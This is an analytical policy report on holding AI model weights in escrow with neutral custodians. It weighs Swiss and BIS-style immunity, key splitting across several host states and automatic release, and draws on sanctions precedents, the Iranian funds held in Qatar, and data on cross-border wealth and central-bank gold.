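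### When Switzerland has held out

A small neutral can sometimes hold out against its neighbours. Switzerland refused to adopt the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2014 and kept to that for almost eight years without losing its access to the EU market. The EU had little to gain from a quarrel, because its measures were limited at the time and Switzerland was working to prevent their evasion.

In 1945 Switzerland yielded to the Allies on most points but resisted strong American pressure to freeze Japanese assets. The Swiss National Bank warned the Allies that Japan might retaliate against Switzerland's work as protecting power, which included representing British and American interests in enemy territory and looking after British and American prisoners of war. The Allies then agreed to leave the matter until a suitable moment. They had been careful about Germany for the same reason. In August 1944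 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, opposed pushing the Swiss to break with Berlin because he feared what might happen to prisoners in Germany without Swiss protection.

The Allies showed restraint because they needed something from Switzerland that they could not get elsewhere, not because Switzerland had become stronger on these points. A Geneva custodian that held models only for countries like Turkey would give the EU no such reason for restraint. If the custodian also held copies that EU governments relied on, a Swiss order to break one contract would cast doubt on theirs, and the EU would have to weigh that loss before asking for the order.

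## The case for custody that does not depend on one state

In the Geneva example, the encrypted weights, the key and the custodian are all in Switzerland, so a single Swiss order can stop a release. One remedy is to design the arrangement so that no single government has that power, mainly by dividing the key among several countries. This can remove much of the dependence on Switzerland, but only if the host countries are politically independent of one another. However, most safeguards against a wrongful refusal also make a wrongful release harder to stop.

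### Why countries want a guarantee

On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic gave NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and other organisations in Europe access to its model Claude Mythos 5. Ten days later, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in *Access is Not Safety*, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled its two most advanced models for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The US lifted the order on 1 July.

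The cut-off lasted 19 days, too short to trigger a contract like Turkey's, which allows release after 30. A two-week limit would have given Turkey a permanent copy of a leading model over a dispute that was nearly finished. A custodian can in principle correct a mistaken payment, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a set of weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access and keep any weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them. Many developers publish their weights openly, and a country that has downloaded such a model needs no custodian. Escrow is therefore worth the trouble only for closed models that are clearly better than the open ones. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The open Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on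 average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. The gap is narrowing, but it is still large enough to matter to a government.

### What researchers have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme for holding AI weights in a neutral state for another country. Several authors have proposed parts of one, usually for other purposes.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals. Their worry is that a rival might attack first if it expected American AI to threaten its survival. The US could place money, chips or other assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. They see three difficulties:

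- If the US gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait for that date and then break its promise.
- A deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and powerful AI could make the US so rich that it no longer cared about the loss.
- A country strong enough to overrun its rivals might also take the deposit back by force.

One proposal to ease the problem of dates is for the US to keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control. The US could keep using them remotely as long as it kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them if the US broke it. Its proponents call these ideas speculative and think the US is very unlikely to agree to them today.

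The scheme relies on the host's power to seize what it holds, and Turkey fears that power. The size of the deposit would worry Turkey less, since it wants the deposit. But if a custodian destroyed the weights to keep them from a thief, Turkey would have nothing.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes closer to the Geneva arrangement. It proposes a data centre in a neutral country where rival states can check each other's compliance with AI agreements without seeing each other's secrets. Both sides inspect the building and its hardware, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. One state supplies records of its AI work, the other supplies tests, and both learn only the results.

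They concede that the host country "retains the ability to seize that location by force if needed." They therefore suggest that each party might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the computers without the other's consent. They also suggest building facilities in several countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to shut one down. They think construction could plausibly begin at once, but the site would need protection against attack by states, and they know of no robust public solution to that problem.

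A right to wipe the machines suits verification better than it suits escrow. If two rivals fall out and wipe a verification site, they lose a place to check on each other, which they can rebuild. But if the French company could wipe the Geneva copy, it could do so on the day the EU cut Turkey off. An escrow arrangement would have to let somebody other than the supplier decide whether to wipe the machines, and accept a higher risk of theft.

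Other proposals pair limits on AI with a promise of access. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor each country's rules for the most advanced AI. Only countries that complied could import the best chips. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from a Geneva foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a binding agreement on extreme risks, linked to commitments to help other countries obtain AI. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions on weapons with a promise to share peaceful technology. Stauffacher acknowledges that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers have kept that promise badly, and wants the help with AI, in the form of open models and shared computing centres, to come early and with funding.

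These bargains would give many countries more AI, but they offer little to a country that has fallen out with its suppliers. Belfield's scheme works because members can withhold chips from a state that breaks the rules. A stronger threat makes the rules easier to enforce, but it also leaves a country like Turkey less able to count on its access.

### Treaty immunity

Switzerland already hosts valuables that its government has promised by treaty not to touch. They belong to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel and its depositors. The bank opened in 1930 to deal with German reparations and now serves central banks. Its protection works in three steps, which BIS's *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) sets out:

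1. Switzerland agreed with six other governments to grant the bank a charter, and not to repeal or change it without their consent.
2. Under Article 10, the bank's property and everything deposited with it are immune, in peace and in war, from seizure, confiscation and "any other similar measures."
3. If Switzerland and the bank disagree about what the charter means, an international tribunal decides.

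A custodian of AI weights could seek the same status. Article 26 of Switzerland's *Gaststaatgesetz* (2007), its law on hosting international organisations, allows the Federal Council to conclude treaties that grant immunities. The treaty would need careful wording, because the BIS's 1930 charter does not list freezes, and a depositor would have to argue that a freeze is a "similar measure." The bank's 2021 agreement with Sweden, which covers an office in Stockholm, does list "freeze" among the forbidden measures. A protocol that 16 governments signed in 1936 extends the bank's immunities to assets it has placed with others, according to the BIS. A weights custodian that kept backup copies abroad would need a similar clause.

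Under such a treaty, Switzerland could not freeze the weights by ordinance, as it froze Russian accounts in 2022, without breaking its commitment to every other signatory. The treaty therefore raises T in the sceptic's inequality.

The BIS's conduct in 2022 shows the weakness of this protection. On 10 March it suspended the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings (Reuters, *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). The BIS acted itself, so Switzerland did not have to seize anything. A BIS spokeswoman said the bank was following the sanctions "as applicable" and would not be "an avenue for sanctions to be circumvented" (RTÉ, *Bank for International Settlements suspends Russian central bank*). Ukraine's central bank had appealed to the BIS to act (National Bank of Ukraine, *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*).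 The Reuters report does not mention any Russian deposits, so it is unclear whether the BIS also refused to pay money out.

Article 10 stops governments from interfering with the BIS, but it does not oblige the BIS to serve any particular customer. The central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan founded the BIS together with a group of American banks. The BIS has strong reasons to follow the sanctions of its members' countries, whatever its immunities, because of who its members are and because it needs to trade in their currencies.

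A custodian with friendlier owners might not have resisted the pressure either. Brazil, India, China and South Africa set up the New Development Bank with Russia, and none of the four had imposed sanctions on Russia. Yet on 3 March 2022, a week before the BIS acted, the New Development Bank (2022) announced that it had put new transactions in Russia on hold, citing "unfolding uncertainties and restrictions." The most likely reason is that it borrows on international markets and did not want to alarm its lenders. Its step was milder than the BIS's because it covered only new business. A custodian that did the same would have refused new deposits from Turkey but might still have released an existing one.

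A treaty for AI weights could correct the fault in the BIS model by requiring the custodian to release the weights when the condition was met, whatever sanctions its members had adopted. The board would then formally have no discretion, but it could still delay the release by asking for more evidence that the condition had been met. A delay of a few months would harm Turkey considerably.

### Splitting the key

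Cryptography allows a bigger change, because the host no longer has to hold the weights at all. The arrangement would run as follows:

1. The French company encrypts the weights with a long random number, the key, and gives Turkey the encrypted file immediately. Turkey cannot use the file without the key.
2. The company splits the key into five shares and sends one to a custodian in each of five countries. Any three shares are enough to rebuild the key.
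3. If the service is cut off for more than thirty days, Turkey asks each custodian for its share.
4. Once it has three shares, Turkey rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and runs the model on its own computers.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the usual way of splitting a key. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 3, and draws the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x². It gives each of the five hosts one height of the curve, taken at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These heights are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Anyone with three of them can work out the curve and read off the key at x = 0. The first three, for example, give 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two heights are not enough, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through the same two points. Real systems use very large numbers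 and calculate with remainders, so that two hosts together learn nothing about the key.

The weights of a large model fill terabytes, but a strong encryption key is only 32 bytes, short enough for a custodian to write on a slip of paper. A Swiss freeze could still forbid the custodian in Geneva to hand over its share of the key, but it could not reach the other four shares or the encrypted file, which would already be in Turkey.

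Turkey would need proof that the file contains the promised model and not an older one. A data centre like the one Harack and colleagues describe could provide it. Both sides would watch the model answer test questions there. They would then immediately encrypt the model and record a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file. The company would also need a separate key for each country it supplied, because releasing a shared key to one country would unlock every other country's copy.

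The closest published proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note about a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all human work. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, if this proves technically feasible, and two-thirds of them, or six, would have to consent to decryption. This is meant to stop the US from taking the models for itself. All the other founders are close partners of the US, so they would be poor custodians for a country in a dispute with Washington.

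Some researchers would go further and require several parties to cooperate every time the model runs. When *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reviewed the cryptographic methods for this, even the best made a model run about 100 times slower. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tried dividing the model itself. They removed parts of trained models and measured how much new training it took to restore their original performance on image recognition and video games. The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and their place in the model. A careless split might therefore let one party rebuild the rest with fairly little training.

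*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related design in which an internationally monitored data centre runs one essential layer of a model and other computers run the rest. This would reassure a supplier that feared misuse, but whoever ran that layer could cut Turkey off at any time, which would restore the host's veto. The paper also describes weights that only certain chips can decrypt. Turkey could then run the model without daily permission but could not easily copy it to other machines. This design is vulnerable to physical attacks that extract the chips' secret keys, and Turkey would have the chips in its own buildings for years.

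### How much five hosts help

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each host refuses a proper request with probability 0.1. With a single host, release succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With five hosts, release succeeds if three, four or all five agree. If they decide independently, the probability is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

or 99.1 per cent. The risk of failure falls from one in ten to less than one in a hundred.

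Now suppose three of the five hosts belong to one sanctions bloc and always act together. Their three shares are enough for release and the other two are not, so the bloc alone decides the outcome. Release therefore succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, as with a single host. The bloc could also combine its shares to rebuild the key for itself, so if its spies could copy the encrypted file from Turkey, it would have the model.

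The table shows how the result changes with the number of hosts that act together and the number of shares needed.

| Hosts that act together | Success if three shares are needed | Success if four shares are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| Two | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| Three | 90.0% | 89.1% |

Requiring four shares stops a bloc of three from rebuilding the key on its own. But it also removes nearly all the gain in reliability, and in two of the three cases it is slightly less reliable than a single host.

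In a real dispute, the hosts' refusals would be far from independent. Austria and Ireland are neutral in military matters but belong to the EU and must apply its sanctions, and Switzerland has adopted nearly all the EU's packages against Russia. In a quarrel between Turkey and the EU, these three hosts would probably make the same decision, and their chance of refusing would be much higher than one in ten. Even if only two of the five hosts were certain to refuse, all three of the others would have to agree. If each of those three refused a tenth of the time, the chance of that would be 73 per cent, so Turkey would do better with a single such host, which would agree 90 per cent of the time.

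Suppose the five hosts split into two camps, one on the EU's side and one on Turkey's. One camp would hold at least three shares. If it was the EU's camp, it could block the release, and if it was Turkey's, it could hand over the key even without a cut-off. Changing the number of shares would not solve this, because one camp can block a release whenever the other has too few shares to carry it out alone. If each camp had two shares and the fifth host was uncommitted, that host would decide, and Turkey would again depend on the neutrality of a single state.

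A split key therefore needs several hosts that would judge the request on its merits and that have different trading partners and allies. Splitting the key makes existing neutral states more useful as custodians, but it adds little if there is only one.

### Automatic release

Under a split key, a host can still block its own share by doing nothing. Automatic release is meant to take that choice away. In a simple version, each custodian keeps its share in a sealed device, and the French company sends the device a signed message every day to confirm that the service is running. If the messages stop for thirty days, the device sends its share to Turkey without anyone's approval.

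A government that wanted to stop the release could use the thirty days to find the device and unplug it. Turkey could ask to keep the devices in Turkey, where no host could reach them, but then the company would have to trust that Turkish engineers could not open them early.

Patell and Guest consider a similar mechanism, in which key American assets would lock or degrade automatically if the US launched a first strike. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. If one party reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions returned after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They are unsure whether an automatic system should have an override of this kind. A powerful state might abuse it, but without one there could be "disastrous false positives."

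For AI weights, a false positive would be a release when nobody had cut Turkey off. Stauffacher notes that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused failures in banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. If Turkey's AI service had run through such a centre and repairs had taken more than a month, the devices would have released the key even though neither France nor the EU had cut off the service. Turkey could also cause a false positive on purpose by blocking the company's traffic at its own border and waiting. A device that looked for a published sanctions order would be harder to fool, but somebody would have to judge whether the order covered the service, and that person could be pressured.

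Automatic devices might also all release at once. If every customer state had held an encrypted copy with a thirty-day device in June 2026, and the American order had lasted eleven days longer, all of them would have gained access to the model at the same time, including any government whose use of it had worried the Americans.

The BIS has already carried out a transfer that outside governments had no lawful way to stop. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, it moved gold from an account that the Bank of England was fairly sure belonged to the Czech national bank. The British believed the receiving account belonged to Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank. By the end of the month, the new holder had sent about £4 million of the gold to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and sold the rest in London. In its own wartime history, the Bank of England concluded that none of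 the seventeen governments in the original agreement, including Britain and France, could have acted without violating the BIS's immunity.

The immunity that would protect Turkey's deposit from a Swiss freeze also protected this transfer. An invader or coup leaders in Ankara could give the custodians instructions that looked valid. An automatic device could not distinguish these from legitimate instructions, while human custodians might at least hesitate.

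A compromise would let the release go ahead after thirty days unless three of the five hosts voted to stop it. Governments often avoid decisions that will anger somebody, and under this rule a host that did nothing would help Turkey rather than block it. The hosts could still stop an invader or a faked cut-off. A bloc with three votes could also prevent a proper release, but it would have to act openly and within the thirty days.

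### The supplier's government

Even with a perfect set of hosts, Turkey would depend on the government of the country where the model is made. An order like the American one of June 2026 could stop a company from depositing the weights, or from replacing them when a new version came out.

Replacement matters because an old copy loses value quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that found better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years without an update, a country could train a model as good as the one in escrow with an eighth of the original computing power. Turkey would also need computers to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Turkey could afford that, but the best chips come from American companies, and Washington controls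 their export too.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey instead want mid-sized economies to pool their money, energy and computing power and train models together, so that each member has access as a part-owner. This would remove the foreign supplier and most of the need for escrow. But they estimate that Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, and expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. For some years, members would probably have secure access to a weaker model than the one Turkey wanted to put in escrow.

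## Whether other host states are safer and whether assets have moved to them

A country that distrusts Switzerland could pick another host, or split the key among several. Austria and Ireland would protect it less from EU sanctions than Switzerland would. Singapore and the Gulf states would probably protect it better from the EU, but not from the United States. Owners of financial assets have worried about Switzerland since 2022, and some have kept new money out. The published figures show no mass withdrawal, but they are too coarse to rule out a moderate one.

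### What other hosts did after February 2022

| Host | Basis of its neutrality | Who can press it most | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanent neutrality, recognised in 1815 | EU, United States | Adopted the EU's sanctions and froze listed Russians' assets |
| Austria | Constitutional law of 1955 | EU, whose sanctions bind it | Applied the EU's sanctions |
| Ireland | Government policy | EU, whose sanctions bind it | Applied the EU's sanctions |
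| Singapore | Habit of staying out of alliances | United States, China | Imposed its own, narrower measures on Russia |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Habit of dealing with all sides | United States | Imposed no sanctions on Russia, but its banks came under American threat |
| Qatar | Habit of mediating, alongside close military ties to Washington | United States | Agreed with the United States in 2023 to deny Iran its money |

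EU sanctions apply in Austria and Ireland as soon as they take effect, whereas Switzerland adopts new listings some weeks later. But new EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so Austria or Ireland could veto a measure against a depositor, which Switzerland cannot do. Neither country vetoed the sanctions on Russia in 2022, and a host would have to be very determined to block a policy of all 27 member states over one custody contract.

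Singapore restricted some exports to Russia and required its financial firms to freeze the assets of four Russian banks. It did not copy the EU's long list of individuals, so a rich Russian with no tie to those banks could keep using an account there. Turkey would find this less reassuring, because Singapore targeted institutions close to the Russian state, and the beneficiary of the escrowed weights would itself be a state.

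The UAE imposed no sanctions on Russia, which made it attractive to Russians. The lawyer Enzo Caputo, quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss banks count cost of Russia sanctions*, had clients who wanted to turn their Swiss assets into gold and move them to Dubai. But banks in a country without sanctions may still turn Russian clients away. A Dubai bank makes dollar payments through an account at a bank in New York. Washington cannot order the Dubai bank to freeze a client's money, but it can order the New York bank to close that account, so the Dubai bank could lose its entire dollar business for the sake of one client's fees. In December 2023 Washington threatened to impose these secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's war industry.

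Banks can react to this risk before anyone threatens them. *Credit Suisse, Societe Generale, Bank of China's Singapore branch halt financing deals* (The Straits Times, 2022) cites a single unnamed source who said that Bank of China's Singapore branch stopped financing deals in Russian oil within four days of the invasion because it feared Western sanctions. Singapore had not yet published the details of its own measures, and the bank's owner, the Chinese state, opposed sanctions. A week later, analysts were warning other Chinese banks with business abroad to take extra care, according to *Chinese financial institutions reassess business dealings in Russia in wake of sanctions* (Peng and Cheng, 2022). A small custodian in Dubai would probably be at least as cautious.

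### The Iranian money in Qatar

Qatar has held about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue since 2023, and Iran may use it only on agreed conditions. This is probably the closest recent parallel to an escrow between hostile states.

South Korean banks had held Iran's $6 billion since 2019, after the United States banned all Iranian oil exports. In September 2023 Washington let the money move to Qatar as part of a deal that freed five Americans from detention in Iran. The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026) reports that Qatar was chosen because it had mediated the deal and both sides trusted it, its banks were stable and used to sensitive accounts, and South Korea wanted to be rid of the problem.

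The money went into special accounts supervised by Qatar's central bank. Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods, and the US Treasury reviewed each request. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said "we retain the right to freeze them", according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which Iran backs, attacked Israel. Five days later the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, told Democratic members of Congress in a closed meeting that Qatar would not release any of the $6 billion. A source called the arrangement a "quiet understanding" (CBS News, *U.S. reaches "quiet understanding" with Qatar not to release $6 billion*). A White House spokesman confirmed to Crowley and Rappeport (2023, *U.S. and Qatar Deny Iran Access to $6 Billion From Prisoner Deal*) that Iran had not yet spent any of the money, so Iran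 could not have misused it.

The accounts were still closed when Iran and the United States negotiated in 2026. In May, Iran's chief negotiator went to Qatar to demand $12 billion as part of a first memorandum, with another $12 billion possibly to follow. The National (2026) reports that Qatar denied having offered the money. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods* describes a later plan to let Iran start by buying food and medicine with the $6 billion.

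On 29 June President Masoud Pezeshkian announced that Qatar would release the $6 billion (Associated Press, *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released*, 2026). American officials replied that Iran had not received any frozen assets (Subash, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar*, 2026). The next day a Qatari spokesman said that none of the money had gone to Tehran and that its release depended on the talks. President Trump wanted Iran to spend it on American goods under strict oversight. The New Arab adds that the United States had discussed using some Iranian assets to compensate Gulf states for war damage, in which case Iran might never get the full sum. In early July 2026, almost three years after the transfer, Iran still had not received the money.

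Qatar describes itself as a mediator that carries out whatever Washington and Tehran agree. That is probably accurate, and it explains why Iran got nothing, since the two governments did not agree on a release. It also means that Qatar did not clearly break a promise, because Iran had accepted from the start that the US Treasury would review every payment. The Geneva contract would avoid this problem, because a release would not need approval from Paris or Brussels.

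The way Qatar closed the accounts is more worrying for a depositor. Qatar acted on a private understanding between officials after an ally of the accounts' owner carried out an attack, and no court was involved. Owners of assets in Switzerland can at least read the ordinance and appeal, though appeals are slow.

Political distance from Washington may not protect assets either. The New Arab cites estimates that put Iran's frozen assets worldwide at $100 billion to $120 billion. China holds the most, with more than $20 billion. A likely reason is that Chinese banks fear secondary sanctions, though China may also prefer that Iran spend the money on Chinese goods.

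A depositor therefore has to choose a host based on which government it expects to quarrel with. In the Geneva example that government is the EU or France, and Singapore would be a better host than Switzerland because it depends far less on the EU market. If the order to cut Turkey off came from Washington, as the order of June 2026 did, none of the hosts in the table would be a comfortable choice. Weights stored in Dubai or elsewhere in the Gulf would also be at physical risk, since data centres in the region were struck in 2026.

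### Cross-border wealth

If owners had concluded that Switzerland was unsafe, we would expect them to have moved some of their money to other countries. The amount they moved is also evidence about R, the lost custody business in the sceptics' inequality.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimates how much wealth people keep outside their home countries by booking centre, the place where a bank records the account. The 2025 growth rates below come from BCG's annual wealth report, *The Great Reordering* (Kahlich, Kessler and colleagues, 2026).

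| Booking centre | Cross-border wealth, 2025 ($ trillion) | Growth in 2025 | Sanctions on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.95 | 10.7% | None of its own |
| Switzerland | 2.94 | 7.6% | The EU's |
| Singapore | 2.1 | 10.3% | Its own, narrower |
| United States | 1.6 | 7.7% | Its own |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 | 7.0% | Its own |
| UAE | 0.7 | 11.1% | None |
| Luxembourg | 0.6 | 7.1% | The EU's |

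Hong Kong overtook Switzerland in cross-border wealth for the first time, by about $10 billion according to the totals in The Star's *Hong Kong overtakes Switzerland as world's top cross-border wealth hub* (2026). The two centres that imposed no sanctions of their own also grew fastest, as one would expect if owners were moving assets to avoid sanctions.

But Singapore did impose sanctions, and it grew almost as fast as the UAE. Switzerland kept pace with the United States and grew slightly faster than Britain and Luxembourg. The split between fast-growing and mature regions fits the figures better than the split between hosts with and without sanctions. More than 60 per cent of the wealth in Hong Kong comes from mainland China, and a strong stock market lifted its value in 2025. BCG's Dean Frankle attributed Hong Kong's overtaking of Switzerland mainly to "the rise of Asia", in The Jordan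 Times' *Overtaken by Hong Kong in global wealth management, Swiss keep cool*. BCG had long expected Hong Kong to take the lead, but not until 2027, according to Michael Kahlich in finews.asia's *Global Wealth Report* (2026).

Switzerland lost little ground in 2025. Its share of cross-border wealth slipped from about 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, while the worldwide total grew by 8.4 per cent to $15.7 trillion. Keeping its share would have left Switzerland with roughly $20 billion more. These figures cover a single year, so they miss any owner who left in the spring of 2022. Early in 2023 the Financial Times put Switzerland's share of the world's offshore wealth at a quarter, which would mean a much bigger decline since then, but the newspaper may have used a different definition from BCG's.

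In 2026 some money moved towards Switzerland. Kahlich and colleagues describe "flight-to-safety flows" from the Middle East and warn that flows into the UAE could turn negative because of the conflict there. An owner in the Gulf may well think a Swiss freeze much less likely than war at home.

Clients can also change booking centre without changing banks. Switzerland's UBS is the largest wealth manager in Asia, with $781 billion under management in Asia-Pacific in March 2026. A nervous client can stay with UBS and open the next account in Singapore. The bank would keep the fees, but less of the client's money would be within Switzerland's reach.

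### Swiss banking statistics

Assets under management at banks in Switzerland fell by 11 per cent in 2022, the year of the sanctions, from 8,833 billion francs to 7,847 billion. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Banking Barometer 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to the markets, and the main Swiss share index dropped 17 per cent that year. The total then recovered to 9,729 billion at the end of 2025 and 10,120 billion by May 2026.

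Foreign clients' assets grew by 5.7 per cent in 2025, and those of clients living in Switzerland by 4.0 per cent. But the foreign share of assets fell from 49.3 per cent in 2015 to 45.9 per cent in 2025. The association attributes the fall mainly to the strong franc. Foreign clients hold more of their money in euros and dollars, which are worth less in francs when the franc rises. A comparison of 2015 with 2025 cannot show whether anything changed in 2022.

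None of these totals separates withdrawals from changes in prices. If foreign clients had withdrawn 100 billion francs in 2022 because of the sanctions, it would have hurt private bankers badly, but it would have been only about a tenth of that year's fall, and nobody could distinguish it from the drop in share prices.

The association's report also puts cross-border private wealth at 2,945.7 billion francs, up 7.6 per cent. Both numbers match BCG's, but BCG's total is in dollars. The association probably reprinted BCG's estimate with the wrong currency, so its report does not count as a second source for the estimate.

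If Russian clients left, the totals would barely change. The State Secretariat for International Finance puts the Russian share of cross-border assets in Switzerland in the low single digits of percent, which is lower than the bankers' own estimate would imply. Their departure would also be weak evidence about trust, since Swiss law restricted Russian deposits and many banks no longer wanted Russian clients. Swissinfo reports that in the run-up to the invasion, many wealthy Russians were already putting assets in relatives' names or otherwise trying to shield them from political interference.

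### What bankers say about their clients

Chinese clients are a better test because Switzerland has not sanctioned them, so they can choose whether to bank there. In early 2023 the Financial Times interviewed senior bankers at six of Switzerland's ten biggest banks, and all of them said that rich Chinese clients had become more worried about keeping money in the country (republished by Swissinfo as *Swiss banks say rich Chinese clients worried about sanction prospects*). A director in charge of one bank's Asian business claimed to have statistical evidence that "literally hundreds" of people had dropped plans to open accounts. Some banks were rehearsing what they would do if relations with China broke down. An American diplomat in Bern said that colleagues there were watching Chinese wealth in Switzerland closely.

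The interviews are weak evidence in some respects, because the bankers were anonymous and had a commercial interest in lighter sanctions, and the director did not publish the evidence. One senior industry figure disagreed, having spoken to Chinese clients who were wary but "not staying away yet". Still, six banks gave similar reports, and these concerned new accounts, which clients can decline to open without the trouble of moving existing ones.

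One banker said that most Chinese clients were entrepreneurs with fortunes of 10 to 50 million francs. If 300 such clients had each kept 30 million away from that director's bank, it would have lost 9 billion francs. That is slightly more than all the private Russian assets Switzerland has frozen, but about a thousandth of the assets that banks in Switzerland manage. The director could therefore have been entirely right even if the effect didn't show up in national statistics.

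Other clients feared that Switzerland would go on to sanction more countries. In finews.asia's *Overseas Bank Clients Question Swiss Neutrality*, Patrick Stauber, who runs the Swiss wealth manager Marcuard Heritage, confirmed on the record that clients were worried. The article also mentions concerns in Latin America. But while Caputo's Russian clients wanted to leave for Dubai, he was also hearing from wealthy people in the Baltic region who wanted to move money to Switzerland, because they feared a Russian invasion and cared more about Switzerland's distance from the fighting than about its sanctions policy.

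The most systematic study is the Swiss Bankers Association's *Interconnected geopolitical risks facing the Swiss financial centre* (2024), produced with the consultancy zeb. The researchers analysed more than 130 publications, interviewed 22 bankers and other experts, and had 38 experts assess how the risks affect one another. They then simulated the effects on six kinds of banking business. Switzerland's approach to international sanctions ranked as the most important of 34 risks.

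The ranking measures experts' fears and doesn't show whether clients moved assets. The study's warning that clients from the global south could withdraw assets is a forecast. Norman Karrer of zeb went further in Swissinfo's *Swiss banks fret over sanctions risk to wealth business*, saying that less money had come "from some countries in recent years", but he did not name the countries or give amounts. The association was also promoting a policy, as its deputy head, August Benz, used the occasion to suggest that Switzerland consider its own sanctions policy.

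Clients had other reasons to hesitate. Alongside the sanctions, Swissinfo lists the erosion of banking secrecy under foreign pressure, the growth of Asian rivals, and the March 2023 collapse of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank. The collapse did not start the worry about sanctions, since one of the bankers interviewed by the Financial Times had already heard Chinese clients ask about them in late 2022. By the 2024 study, the effects of the sanctions and the collapse are much harder to separate.

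### Where central banks keep their gold

Central banks are closer to Turkey's position than private clients are, because they are arms of governments and choose where to store valuables with future disputes in mind. The World Gold Council, an association of gold miners, asks them every year where they keep their gold. In the 2026 survey, the share naming the Swiss National Bank fell from 12 to 6 per cent, according to Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months* (2026).

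The figures for the Bank of England and the New York Federal Reserve also fell. But the World Gold Council's *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026) warns that the figures for all other answers may be lower because 20 per cent of central banks preferred not to answer, up from 8 per cent the year before. The last two columns below exclude the banks that declined, on the assumption that the published percentages include them.

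| Where central banks store gold | 2025 | 2026 | 2025, of those that answered | 2026, of those that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 64% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| At home | 59% | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| New York Federal Reserve | 17% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Swiss National Bank | 12% | 6% | 13% | 8% |

After this correction, the figures for London and New York do not fall, but the Swiss figure still falls by slightly more than a third. Of the published evidence on depositors' behaviour, this result comes closest to showing that governments now trust Switzerland in particular less.

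This is limited evidence, though. In the 2024 survey, as reported by ThePrint, 58 central banks answered the question on storage. In a group of that size, a drop from 12 to 6 per cent means three or four banks, and different banks may take part each year. The drop also came four years after the freeze on Russian assets. As Devitt (2026) points out, banks that had brought gold home were not asked where they had stored it before, so it is not known how much came from Bern.

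Surveys of reserves as a whole show the reaction to the Russian freeze more clearly. In 2023 the investment company Invesco surveyed 57 central banks and 85 sovereign wealth funds. Inquirer's *Countries repatriating gold in wake of sanctions against Russia* reports that 68 per cent kept reserves at home, up from 50 per cent in 2020, and that almost 60 per cent said the freeze had made gold more attractive. In the World Gold Council's surveys, the share storing some gold at home rose from 35 per cent in 2023 to a peak of 59 per cent in 2025. Engineering News' *Central bank gold reserves surge amid global uncertainty, survey reveals* (2025) also reports this peak.

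Many central banks responded to the freeze by keeping more gold at home, though some have also spread their gold over more foreign vaults. In the 2026 survey, 10 per cent said they had added foreign vaults in the past year, up from 2 per cent. Turkey cannot simply bring the model home as a central bank can bring home its own gold, because the French company would not let it keep a usable copy there before the condition for release was met. The nearest equivalent to keeping gold at home is the split-key arrangement.

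### What data would settle the question

Banks know how much money clients from each country deposited and withdrew, but their statistics leave this out. A researcher with those figures could compare clients who might one day face sanctions with clients who almost certainly will not.

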